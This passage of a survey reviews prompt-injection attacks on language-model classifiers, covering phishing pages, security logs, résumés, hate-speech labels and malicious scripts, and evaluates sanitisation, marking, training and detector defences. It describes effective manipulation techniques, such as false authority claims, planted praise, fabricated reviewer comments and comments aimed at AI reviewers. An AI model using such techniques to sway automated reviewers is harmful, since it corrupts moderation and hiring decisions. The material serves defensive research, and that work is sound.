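Compared with the short prompt, InjectDefuser prevents 28 errors per 100 manipulated phishing pages when used with Gemma 3, but adds about 19 errors per 100 harmless pages. If both kinds of error count equally, it reduces total errors only when the service receives at least two manipulated phishing pages for every three harmless ones. Very few services would see such a mix. An operator with a weak model may do better to replace the model than to add warnings to its prompt.

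InjectDefuser adds little expense or processing time by comparison. It adds at least 573 tokens to each prompt, which cost about $0.0007 with GPT-5, and a few dozen more when it supplies brand addresses. Its own processing took 3.08 of the 14.65 seconds spent on an average page.

Koide and colleagues wrote their messages in advance and did not test an adaptive attacker, who could have revised them after seeing the defence. The 0.3% for GPT-5 therefore applies only to those 25 messages, and a determined attacker might do better.

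### False authority in security logs

A security log records activity on a computer network, including the web addresses people request and the usernames they try, so an intruder can write part of it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether intruders could use this to hide. For each test, they generated 200 logs, 120 of which recorded attacks, and injected text into those 120. The classifier was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

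Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions changed no labels, even without protection. The model could evidently recognise these attacks, so difficult logs probably don't explain its failures with other injections. False claims of authority, which presented the injected text as a decision by security staff, were much more effective. Text that imitated the prompt's structure had a smaller effect.

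| Protection | Malicious logs hidden by false authority | Hidden by imitated structure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% |
| Tagged fields and a warning | 15% | 17% |
| Tags, warning and keyword scrubbing | 22% | 22% |
| Tags, warning and constrained output | 33% | 16% |

Pandey and Bhujang give margins of 7 to 9 percentage points for the main figures. The fall from 68% is reliable for all three protections. The difference between 15% and 33% is also reliable, because their ranges do not overlap. The difference between 15% and 22% is not reliable, so keyword scrubbing may have made no difference. The difference between 22% and 33% is borderline, because it is larger than either margin but the two ranges overlap. No difference in the last column is reliable.

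The poor result for constrained output does not show in the overall average. The researchers also asked the model to summarise logs and recommend responses. Across these two tasks and labelling, injections of all kinds succeeded least often against constrained output, at an average of 11.8%, compared with 26.6% without protection. For labelling alone, the average was 8% with tags and a warning and 12% with constrained output. An operator who only needs labels could choose the wrong protection by relying on the overall average.

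Each test included 80 harmless logs, but the results tables cover only the malicious ones, so they do not show whether a protection also made the model label more harmless logs as attacks.

### What a fixed set of labels protects

Constrained output, like output validation, handles malformed answers but does not stop the model from choosing the wrong permitted label. In the scam message from the beginning, the approving sentence influences the model more than the link does while the model processes the message, before the service restricts the answer.

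Pandey and Bhujang give a similar explanation for the 33%. The keyword scrubber can remove a claim of authority before the model reads it, whereas the output constraint acts after the model has read it. They also suggest that having fewer answers to choose from makes the model more likely to label doubtful cases "benign", but they did not test this separately.

Models are also vulnerable to injected text when asked a narrow question. When Koide and colleagues asked only whether a page requested login details, the injected text succeeded against GPT-5 on 20% of 40 pages and against Llama 4 on 25%.

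*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, by Akdemir and Levy, reports tests by the hiring site Indeed in 2025 that used a fixed set of labels. Five OpenAI models scored résumés against employers' criteria from 0 (no evidence) to 4, and the software guaranteed a valid answer. The 1,200 experiments covered every combination of the five models, ten injected texts and 24 arrangements of prompt and output format. An experiment counted as a successful manipulation if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount.

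The success rate ranged from 0.8% for o4-mini to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. With the best arrangement for each model, it was zero for four of the five models and 20% for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest. A success rate of zero does not rule out smaller effects, because each experiment used 485 criteria and the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. If about a third of the labels started as zeros, as in their full dataset, a rough calculation suggests that the share of zeros had to fall by around ten percentage points for an effect to count.

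Attacks on models that pick from a fixed set of choices can also fail most of the time. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of writing text, on 510 simulated tasks for AI assistants. Injected content shifted the probabilities but seldom made the model pick the attacker's choice. Even after attackers used the model's scores to improve their text, their success rate rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%. Attacks tended to succeed when the correct choice started with a small lead or when the attacker controlled more of the text. A moderation service should therefore expect most successful attacks to involve borderline messages.

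### Malicious scripts and the effect of file size

In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found a script on its platform with thousands of lines of comments written to convince AI reviewers that the code was safe. Comments are notes that a computer ignores when it runs a program. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. Researchers took 100 scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, inserted up to 1,000 such comments, and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict, using 18,400 calls in total.

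With 20 comments, the detection rate fell from 90% to 67% for one of the cheaper models and by five points for another. The other five models flagged at least as many scripts as before. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven flagged more scripts than with none, apparently because so much reassurance looked suspicious. At that volume, two of the three flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals, which can leave an automated service without a verdict. Every script in the test was malicious, so a higher detection rate does not prove better judgement. A model that flagged every file containing comments addressed to AI reviewers would have scored perfectly, even if it made many errors on harmless code.

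File size had a much larger effect than the comments.

| File size | Scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Cloudflare also reports that comments lowered detection most when they made up less than 1% of a file, where average detection fell from 67% to 53%. File size probably explains much of this. A few comments make up such a small share only if the file is large, and the models missed most of the largest files anyway. Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed detection by about seven percentage points at most, and that change came from a group of only three scripts.

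No model could process more than 2.8 MB, so every script over 3 MB lost some of its code before classification. If the malicious lines were in the missing part, no classifier could have found them. Cutting a text to fit is therefore a form of unplanned sanitisation that can remove the decisive evidence. Cloudflare suggests that large amounts of harmless library code also distract a model when the whole file fits. For files over 3 MB, the results do not separate this effect from the loss of code. Cloudflare recommends removing comments and shortening library code before analysis, but its report does not measure how well this works.

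### Praise, argument and other persuasion

Text can influence a model without containing a command. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared general praise of a candidate with an explicit instruction to rate the candidate above everyone else. They asked a model to rank ten invented résumés against a job description and measured how far the manipulated résumé moved in the ranking.

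When all ten candidates had the same experience, a single sentence of praise moved a résumé up by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, and an explicit instruction moved it up by 4.1. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because the average starting place among ten is 5.5. Praise therefore nearly always put the candidate first or close to it. With GPT-4o mini, praise moved a résumé up by only 0.6 places on average, and the instruction moved it up by 2.4.

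The researchers then mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five weaker candidates who had five years. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise moved a weaker candidate up three places on average. If the model had ranked all the stronger candidates first without the praise, an average gain of more than two places would mean that some weaker candidates overtook stronger ones. With GPT-4o mini, praise had almost no effect on the weaker candidates.

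Manipulation helped candidates less as more of them used it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains had nearly vanished once about 80% of equally qualified candidates did so. Only one résumé can rank first, so identical praise in every résumé gives no candidate an advantage. A moderation service normally labels each message separately, so manipulation can still work when many scams use it.

Someone can also try to change a label by disputing it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, asked models whether posts were hateful, showed them a fabricated reviewer's comment in favour of the wrong label, and asked again. Some comments only contradicted the model. Others also gave a plausible reason and proposed a different boundary between hateful and normal posts. The table shows accuracy on one of the two collections of posts.

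| Model | First answer | After plain contradiction | After a reason and a changed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |

GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 had almost the same accuracy on clean text, but plain contradiction lowered Gemini's accuracy by 20 points and GPT-5.1's by only three. Accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of how easily a model could be misled.

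It was easier to make most of the models label a harmless post hateful than the reverse. On the second collection of posts, the strongest comments reduced accuracy by an average of 70% of its original value on harmless posts and 23% on hateful posts. This weakness would help someone who wanted another person's post removed, although manipulators are usually assumed to want approval for their own text.

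One defence placed a comment supporting the correct label before the false comment. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 22.3% to 53.7%. The model then classified 99.8% of hateful posts correctly but only 7.6% of normal ones, because it had started to label nearly everything hateful, much as Gemma 3 became more likely to flag ordinary websites.

These comments arrived through a channel that a model has some reason to trust, and honest reviewers use it to correct real mistakes. Ordinary posters do not have access to that channel. The closest equivalents in a moderation service are appeals and user reports, which the operator should treat as untrusted text, like the post itself.

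### Models from the second half of 2026

Several tests cover decision models, which became popular in late 2026 because they return a label and probabilities quickly, without writing out their reasoning. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Microsoft Decision-1 and two versions of Jev. The models had to compare or calculate with figures on a web page and click the right answer. A comment on the page from an outside party stated either a false answer or a false meaning for the figures, without giving a command.

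Average accuracy was 91.0% without manipulation. In 81.2% of the 1,440 tasks, at least one of the two false comments produced the attacker's answer. False answers worked better on hard problems, where the models were less able to work out the answer themselves. False meanings worked best on easy problems, because the models then calculated correctly from the wrong figures. An instruction to weigh outside claims cautiously made false answers less successful but made false meanings more successful on three of the four models. A warning can apparently lead a model to give a false claim more weight.

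A little reasoning helped far more. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which has the same underlying model but can reason before it answers. On manipulated pages, the decision model was right 38.5% of the time, while GPT-6 Luna was right 95.8% of the time, using fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. This comparison covered only 48 tasks, all with an answer that the model could check by calculation. A moderation model often has nothing comparable to check, so it may gain less. In Indeed's tests, reasoning models were not always more resistant. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted best, but o3-mini, which also reasons, did worse than GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

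In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to moderation, sorting news articles by topic. They added a false note about an editorial decision and gave the models no protective instructions. The note made GPT-6 Luna choose the attacker's label for 60% of articles, Kimi K3 for 27% and Qwen3.8 Flash for 21%. Each wrong answer was one of the permitted labels, so output validation would have accepted it.

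The researchers also tried to catch these errors by raising an alarm when the model was unsure. They set the alarm to go off for at most 5% of unmanipulated articles. It missed 51% to 70% of the changed labels, and at least 99% when the injected text was adapted to the alarm.

Newer models are not reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of labelling texts. It reports that injections succeeded in 26.3% of cases against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. The comparison with Nano is rough because GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did not face all the attacks that other models did.

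Results for a single model can differ just as widely. Plain commands never changed GPT-4o mini's label for a security log, but explicit instructions moved résumés up its rankings in 60% of trials with equally qualified candidates. The tests differed in both wording and evidence. The logs contained clear signs of an attack, while nothing in the identical résumés contradicted the instruction. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated classifier from older published results. It predicted that plain commands would hide 92% of malicious logs, but the actual figure was zero, so an operator cannot safely estimate a model's weaknesses from tests of earlier models.

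### Different definitions of success

The studies use similar names for quite different measurements.

| Study | What counts as a success | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Koide and colleagues | Any output other than "phishing" | Every manipulated page |
| Pandey and Bhujang | The model labels a malicious log harmless | Every malicious log |
| Akdemir and Levy | A significant fall in "no evidence" labels | Every experiment |
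| Baxi and colleagues | The résumé moves up at least one place | Every ranking |
| Li and colleagues | Either of two comments produces the attacker's answer | Every task |
| Yao and colleagues | The label changes to the attacker's choice | Every article not already given that label |

The way researchers group attempts can greatly change the failure rate they report. GPT-5 with InjectDefuser failed on five of 2,000 pages, or 0.3%. If a brand counted as broken whenever the model failed on any of its 200 pages, the same five failures would give a rate of between 10% and 50%, depending on how they were spread across the ten brands. The per-page rate describes an attacker who sends one page at random, while the per-brand rate is closer to the prospects of someone who can keep trying.

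A changed label can also be correct. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited texts for several tasks, including spam and unsafe-content detection, with the aim of preserving the correct answer. Two other language models then answered the edited versions, and an edit counted only if both still gave the original answer. This check reduced the measured success rate against Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%, and against another decision model, AutoTrust, from 48.8% to 12.5%. Many of the apparent successes may have been edits that changed the text's meaning, though the check can also discard genuine successes if an edit fools the checking models too. For injected commands, Lan and colleagues measured how often a model gave any wrong answer and how often it gave the one the attacker wanted. The second rate was always lower, and for Jev the two rates were 54.4% and 49.6%.

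Most of the test material was artificial, which made causes easier to isolate but left out much of what real services receive. The invented résumés differed only in years of experience, and the security logs came from templates. Cloudflare used real scripts with artificial comments. Its clearest result concerned file size, which the researchers had not manipulated, and a test using short, tidy texts could not have revealed that problem.

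## Experiments on removing, rewriting and marking text

Some of the injected text in these experiments was where ordinary readers wouldn't look, so an operator could remove it without changing the visible message. Other kinds of sanitisation change much more of the text. Most researchers have tested them on assistants that carry out tasks or answer questions, so their results may not hold for classifiers.

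### Stripping unseen text and normalising characters

*ResumeShield* presents a tool by Jay Barach that cleans résumés with three filters. One keeps only the text that a browser would display. Another deletes invisible formatting characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones. The last puts a visible marker in place of phrases that look like instructions to the evaluator.

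Barach generated 104 short résumés and put injections in 72 of them, using nine ways of hiding or placing the text. Half of the injections used familiar wording, and half used paraphrases chosen to avoid the phrases on the tool's list.

| Filters in use | Attacks that succeeded (of 72) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Phrase replacement only | 44 | 61.1% |
| Stripping of undisplayed text only | 24 | 33.3% |
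| All three | 12 | 16.7% |

The counts fit a simple explanation. Six of the nine placements depend on the page's code or styling, so stripping stops 48 attacks. The other 24 use invisible characters, look-alike letters or plain visible text. The other two filters catch the 12 of these with familiar wording but miss the 12 that are paraphrased.

Barach also ran a detector on the original files. It missed only four injections, all of them paraphrased and visible. An applicant can therefore evade the phrase list by paraphrasing, but must leave the text visible to evade the checks for concealment. Having to leave it visible constrains the applicant only if a recruiter opens the file. The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 résumés without injections, but with so few documents the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

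A simulated screener produced all these results, so they do not show how accurately a language model would label the cleaned text. Barach's software tests check that a cleaned résumé gets the same score as the original without the injection, which is an easy standard to meet with artificial résumés averaging 462 characters.

Deleting invisible characters can damage ordinary text. Persian spelling uses one, the zero-width non-joiner, to stop neighbouring letters from joining within a word. The plural *khaneh-ha* ("houses") has one between the noun and its ending. Without it, the letters join and change shape, and the word is misspelled. Persian readers will usually still recognise the word, but a word list containing only the correct spelling will not match it, and a language model may split it into different tokens. If the misspelled word is part of a threat, the classifier may lose evidence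 needed to detect it.

ResumeShield's second filter deletes the zero-width non-joiner, which is part of standard Persian spelling, and tests on English résumés could not reveal the damage to Persian text. Replacing look-alike letters carries a similar risk for Russian, because several common Cyrillic letters look exactly like Latin ones. A service that accepts Persian could record where the non-joiner appears, then keep it between two Arabic-script letters and delete it elsewhere.

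### Deleting passages that look like instructions

Suppose a customer complains to a parcel company: "Your driver keeps messaging me. Last night he wrote, 'Send me a photo or I will come back.'" The quoted command is the abuse that the customer is reporting. If a sanitiser deletes it, the classifier receives only the complaint that a driver keeps sending messages, and may label a threat as a routine complaint. If the quotation is kept, a poor classifier may attribute the driver's words to the customer. A better classifier can avoid the second error but not the first, because the deleted words are missing from its input.

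Sanitisers of this kind differ mainly in how they choose what to delete. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to check whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. Software then finds the closest match to those words in the text and removes it. The result depends on whether the model judges that the driver's command belongs in the complaint.

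Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to reproduce a text without any injected instructions. They made the training data from about 19,000 harmless examples, each consisting of a task and some text, by inserting instructions from other examples into the text. They also trained the model on the unaltered examples, for which the correct output is the whole text.

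DataFilter reads the operator's task along with the text, so it can keep commands that are relevant to the task. A version trained without the task stopped every attack in one benchmark, but did so by deleting harmless commands too. DataFilter works poorly with long instructions, so a moderation service would need to supply a short version of its task, which may be hard. "Check this complaint for threats" might be enough for DataFilter to keep the driver's words, but a one-line summary of a long policy would leave out most of its definitions and exceptions.

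*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that deletes instructions addressed to an AI system and keeps those addressed to people. It uses a small model that cannot follow instructions itself and only labels whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI system. The researchers trained the model on 4,000 non-malicious texts that GPT-4 had labelled, and made a second version with additional examples of prompt injection.

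CommandSans would probably keep the driver's command, because he addressed it to a person. If the customer instead reported a post that told moderation software to ban her, CommandSans would delete that instruction, which is the evidence for her report. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesises, but does not test, that a tool of this kind may also mistake the "shall" of a contract or "management directs" in a financial document for an injected command.

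*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (May 2026), by Datta, Umble and colleagues, presents SONAR, which compares each sentence with the operator's instruction. A small language model estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, pₑ, and the probability that it contradicts it, p꜀. For an instruction I and a sentence S, SONAR calculates

a = pₑ(I, S) − p꜀(I, S)

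c = p꜀(S, I)

q = z(c) + z(−a)

Here z converts each score into the number of standard deviations above the average for that text. A high q means that the sentence conflicts with the instruction more than its neighbours do. SONAR flags sentences whose q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and any sentence that the small model classifies as more likely than not to be a command. It then deletes the flagged sentences, everything between the first and the last of them, and nearby sentences closely connected to them.

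SONAR's rules suit an assistant better than a scam classifier. In the scam message, "Click here to confirm your address" and the sentence asking the reviewer for approval are both commands, so SONAR would probably delete both and any text between them. Even if it finds nothing suspicious, it deletes the sentence with the highest q, unless that would leave the text empty.

### What deletion costs assistants

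Wang, Chen and colleagues compared several protections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for assistants that handle things like email, banking and travel. Their assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column shows the result for the most successful of four kinds of attack.

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% |
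| Delimiters around untrusted text | 77.3% | 32.1% |
| User's task repeated after untrusted text | 82.5% | 21.8% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% |

The assistant completed about two fewer tasks out of 97 with DataFilter and about nine fewer with PromptArmor, because PromptArmor sometimes deleted harmless content. The PromptArmor figures come from Wang, Chen and colleagues' own reconstruction of the tool, since its code was not available. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five defences against such attackers, and the attacks succeeded 83% to 99% of the time.

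Das and colleagues also tested CommandSans on AgentDojo, where its second version reduced attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o, from 16.0% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 5.0% to 0.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with CommandSans than without it, Gemini five fewer and Claude four fewer. These changes are small and inconsistent, and may be due to chance. GPT-4o without any protection completed 69.1% of the tasks in this study and 81.4% in the other, so ranking CommandSans against DataFilter from these figures would be misleading.

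Adding injection examples to the training data did not always help. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables, news and code, the version of CommandSans trained only on harmless text reduced attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%. The version also trained on injection examples had done better on AgentDojo, but on BIPIA it reduced attack success only to 26.5%. An operator therefore has to test a sanitiser on the kind of text the service receives.

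CommandSans also left some texts altered. On SEP, which tests whether a model follows instructions found in data, 82% of the cleaned texts exactly matched the versions without an injection. The comparison does not show which words changed in the other 18%. A missing word may not matter to an assistant, but it can matter to a classifier if the word is "not" or part of a link.

Other studies of assistants disagree about whether routine cleaning makes them less useful. *CausalArmor* argues that sanitising every text does so even when nobody is attacking, and proposes cleaning a passage only when it appears to be driving the assistant's next action. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a pair of simple filters achieved either no successful attacks or the lowest attack success rate on four benchmarks, while the assistants remained highly useful. The benchmarks may explain part of that success,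 because many of their tasks do not need the untrusted text. A filter can therefore seem harmless on AgentDojo but remove too much text for moderation. Even for assistants, none of the eight defences that Wang and colleagues tested for their survey combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

### What deletion does to classification

Datta and colleagues also tested protections on a benchmark with five classification tasks: detecting spam, detecting hate speech, classifying sentiment, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each text contained an injected request to do a different task. For example, a text to be checked for spam might contain a request to correct some grammar. The figures below are averages over seven injected tasks.

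| Protection | Injected task carried out | Correct labels under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 17.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| Operator's task repeated after the text | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| SecAlign (training) | 16.5% | 51.1% |
| StruQ (training) | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 8.1% | 55.4% |
| DataFilter | 6.6% | 65.2% |
| SONAR | 3.9% | 62.6% |

Deleting the injection more than tripled the share of correct labels, while adding a warning had almost no effect. The small difference between DataFilter and SONAR is not reliable, because results varied widely between tasks. StruQ stopped more attacks than SecAlign but gave fewer correct labels, so an operator who looked only at attack success would choose the less accurate classifier.

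PromptArmor did no better than no protection, with 17.5% of labels correct. In this study it apparently relied on a model with eight billion parameters, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues had used the much stronger GPT-4.1. A sanitiser that depends on a model's judgement may therefore need a strong model, even if the classifier it protects is weak.

The table omits clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of the remaining errors come from lost evidence and how many the classifier would have made anyway. The injections were also easier to recognise than many in moderation, because a request to correct grammar has nothing to do with spam. A spammer would instead claim that the message is legitimate, which resembles the material the classifier needs.

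Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on harmless text, but with general instructions instead of classification. Scores fell by about four points on average across five models, and by 5.5 at most. A larger fall might have been expected, because the texts averaged only 2.2 sentences and SONAR nearly always deletes one. But the score was designed to measure whether the model had addressed the task, not whether its answer was factually correct, so a classifier that returned the wrong label could still have scored well.

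### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Paraphrasing and retokenisation are both meant to disrupt wording that an attacker has chosen carefully. Paraphrasing rewrites every sentence, while retokenisation breaks words into unusual fragments and drops some at random. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured how much each method reduced accuracy on text that nobody had manipulated.

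| Protection | Clean accuracy: hate speech | Clean accuracy: spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 50% | 90% |
| Retokenisation | 71% | 71% |
| Delimiters around the text | 88% | 92% |
| Operator's task repeated after the text | 88% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 88% | 92% |

Paraphrasing barely affected spam detection but reduced the accuracy of hate-speech detection to chance. A likely reason is that a paraphrased advertisement still offers the same product, whereas hate speech can depend on a particular insult, which a model that tends to produce polite text may soften or leave out. Retokenisation reduced accuracy more than paraphrasing did on spam but less on hate speech, so neither method is less harmful to accuracy in general.

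Liu, Jia and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced attack success in some cases, but concluded that every preventive defence they tested either stopped too few attacks or reduced accuracy too much. Models in 2023 were weaker than current ones, and a better paraphraser might preserve more accuracy.

Datta and colleagues returned to the same benchmark in 2026. In their classification tests, paraphrasing raised the share of correct labels under attack from 17.7% to 55.4%, a smaller increase than with DataFilter or SONAR. They did not repeat the measurement on unmanipulated spam and hate speech, so their results neither confirm nor refute the large loss on hate speech. On harmless general instructions, paraphrasing lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 95.9% to 90.1%.

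Datta and colleagues also found that the paraphraser carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of the cases they inspected. The command then never reached the downstream model, which made the defence look better than it was. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that attackers can inject commands into the rewriting model.

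This is especially dangerous for a classifier, because the attacker can then influence all the text it reads. If the scam message causes the paraphraser to describe it as an ordinary delivery notice, the link and the false urgency may disappear along with the command. Summarising carries the same risk and removes more detail by design. An operator can reduce the damage by giving the classifier both the original and the rewritten text, but the original still contains the injection.

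### Reducing a text to fixed fields

Extraction goes further and replaces the author's sentences with a set of fields. For the scam message, a program might pass on only the sender's address, the links, the stated purpose and whether the sender asks for payment details. This removes most commands, but also tone, context and anything the designer of the fields did not expect. The customer's complaint might become "subject: driver; problem: messages", which again loses the threat.

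Whether extraction resists manipulation depends on what fills in the fields. Ordinary software can copy a link or a date without following any instructions in the text. A field such as "purpose of the message" requires judgement, and a language model that fills it in has to read the untrusted text. Koide and colleagues in effect tested one such field with their narrow question about login details, and injected text sometimes changed the answer.

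None of the sanitiser studies above measures the clean accuracy of a classifier that sees only extracted fields. Extraction also lets visible false claims through. Barach excludes these from *ResumeShield*'s tests, treating them as a verification problem.

### Marking the whole text

Marking keeps every word of the text in the prompt, so no evidence is lost. When Liu, Jia and colleagues tested delimiters, accuracy without an attack stayed at 92% for spam detection and rose from 79% to 88% for hate speech detection. The delimiters probably helped the model identify where the text to be labelled began and ended. A stronger warning can make a classifier flag too much, as happened when Koide and colleagues added their defence to Gemma 3.

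*ResumeShield* reports the strongest result for marking. Its final step deletes any copies of its two markers that the applicant has typed, puts the résumé between the markers, and tells the model never to follow instructions there. With this step and no filters, none of the 72 attacks succeeded.

The result follows from the way Barach built the simulated screener. The program sets aside the operator's instructions and everything inside the fence, then searches the remaining text for commands. If it finds one, it gives the résumé 100 points, so a command inside the fence can never have this effect. Barach acknowledges that the fence would work only partially on a real model, but maintains that the experiment shows separation works better than filtering. The program's rules guarantee that ranking too, so only a test with real models can support it.

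In tests with real models, marking text made attacks less successful but did not stop them all. Tagging fields and adding a warning made false authority claims much less successful in Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests of assistants, delimiters reduced the highest attack success rate only from 42.5% to 32.1%. Weaker models may benefit less. With Llama 3.1 8B on the SEP benchmark, the most successful attack worked 95% of the time without delimiters and 93% with them.

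The delimiters in those tests were the simplest form of spotlighting, a group of methods that make untrusted text look different to the model. Other forms add a special character throughout the text or encode it. Das and colleagues cite a result from spotlighting's inventors in which attack success fell from over 50% to under 2%. The later tests did not include the stronger forms, so they do not contradict that result. Encoding has a drawback for a classifier, because the model has to decode the text correctly before it can judge it.

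Ahmed and colleagues combined three protections in chatbots that look up documents before answering. They screened the user's input, used marking to give retrieved documents less authority than the operator's prompt, and checked the chatbot's answers. Attack success fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. A moderation service, however, could not simply give the message it classifies less influence, because the label has to depend on that message.

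### Training a model to treat text as data

An operator who controls the model can train it to respect the markers. StruQ reserves special delimiter tokens for the operator and trains the model to follow instructions only in the operator's part of the prompt. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction over answers that follow it. Both methods leave the text intact, but the training can change how well the model performs its ordinary tasks.

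Datta and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B trained with SecAlign and StruQ. On harmless general instructions, SecAlign scored 95.9%, the same as the untrained model, while StruQ scored 62.7%. On the simplest attack, the untrained model carried out the injected task 65.9% of the time, SecAlign 38.0% and StruQ 17.3%. An attack counted as successful if the injected answer appeared anywhere in the output. SecAlign often answered the user's question and then the attacker's, which is a serious failure for a chatbot. But a classifier that accepts only one label would ignore the second answer, so the 38.0% rate may overstate SecAlign's weakness in moderation.

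Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model's input instead of relying on delimiters. Normally a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, is the same whoever wrote it. ASIDE leaves the operator's embeddings alone and rotates those of untrusted text by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and replaces each pair as follows:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

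The rotated embedding is at right angles to the original, since x₁ · (−x₂) + x₂ · x₁ = 0. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles within the untrusted text, so similar words remain similar. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs further training to make use of the difference. The software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker cannot undo it by typing a delimiter.

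The researchers trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks, and compared each with a version that had delimiters and an explanatory prompt. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either in the operator's part or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the operator's part but ignored it in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Usefulness hardly changed, except that Mistral 7B did worse on one of the two measures and slightly better on the other.

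ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of injection attacks, from 14.7% to 4.9% on BIPIA's text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on its code tasks. On two sets of attacks from StruQ's tests, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%, though one model, Llama 2 7B, became more vulnerable to the second StruQ set. To check that the rotation itself mattered, Zverev and colleagues removed it from the injected words alone, and the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

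A service that rents a model from another company usually cannot use ASIDE, because it requires access to the model's internals. The experiments measured whether models followed instructions, and did not test moderation or résumé screening. ASIDE may help a classifier recognise that a command to approve a scam came from the scammer. It does not help a classifier spot an invented skill on a résumé, because the genuine skills are also untrusted text and receive the same rotation.

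## Benchmark tests of injection detectors

An operator who cannot retrain a classifier can put an injection detector in front of it. Unlike a sanitiser, the detector leaves the text unchanged, so its value depends on how often it is wrong and on what the service does with flagged text.

### How a detector turns text into a flag

Many detectors are small encoders, which summarise a text as a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. A final layer combines those numbers into a single value z, and the detector converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

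s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

An injection detector flags a text if its score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Developers train an encoder on texts labelled as injections or harmless, so it learns whatever separates the two groups in the training data, which may not be the presence of an injection.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The most text a detector can read at once ranges from 512 to 2,048 tokens, so longer texts must be split into pieces, which can make false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, a harmless text of ten pieces has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged.

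A prompted language model can detect injections without special training. Liu gave two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, a user's request and a piece of text, and asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", much as in *Shieldstral*. An operator can adapt such a detector by editing the question, but it is usually slower than an encoder, and an injected command might influence the detector too.

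Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injections through. Choosing a good threshold takes a lot of harmless text. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, describes using 100 harmless queries to set thresholds for at most 1% false alarms, but one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

Even a perfect detector would not supply the label, because it answers a different question from the classifier.

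| | Contains an injection | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
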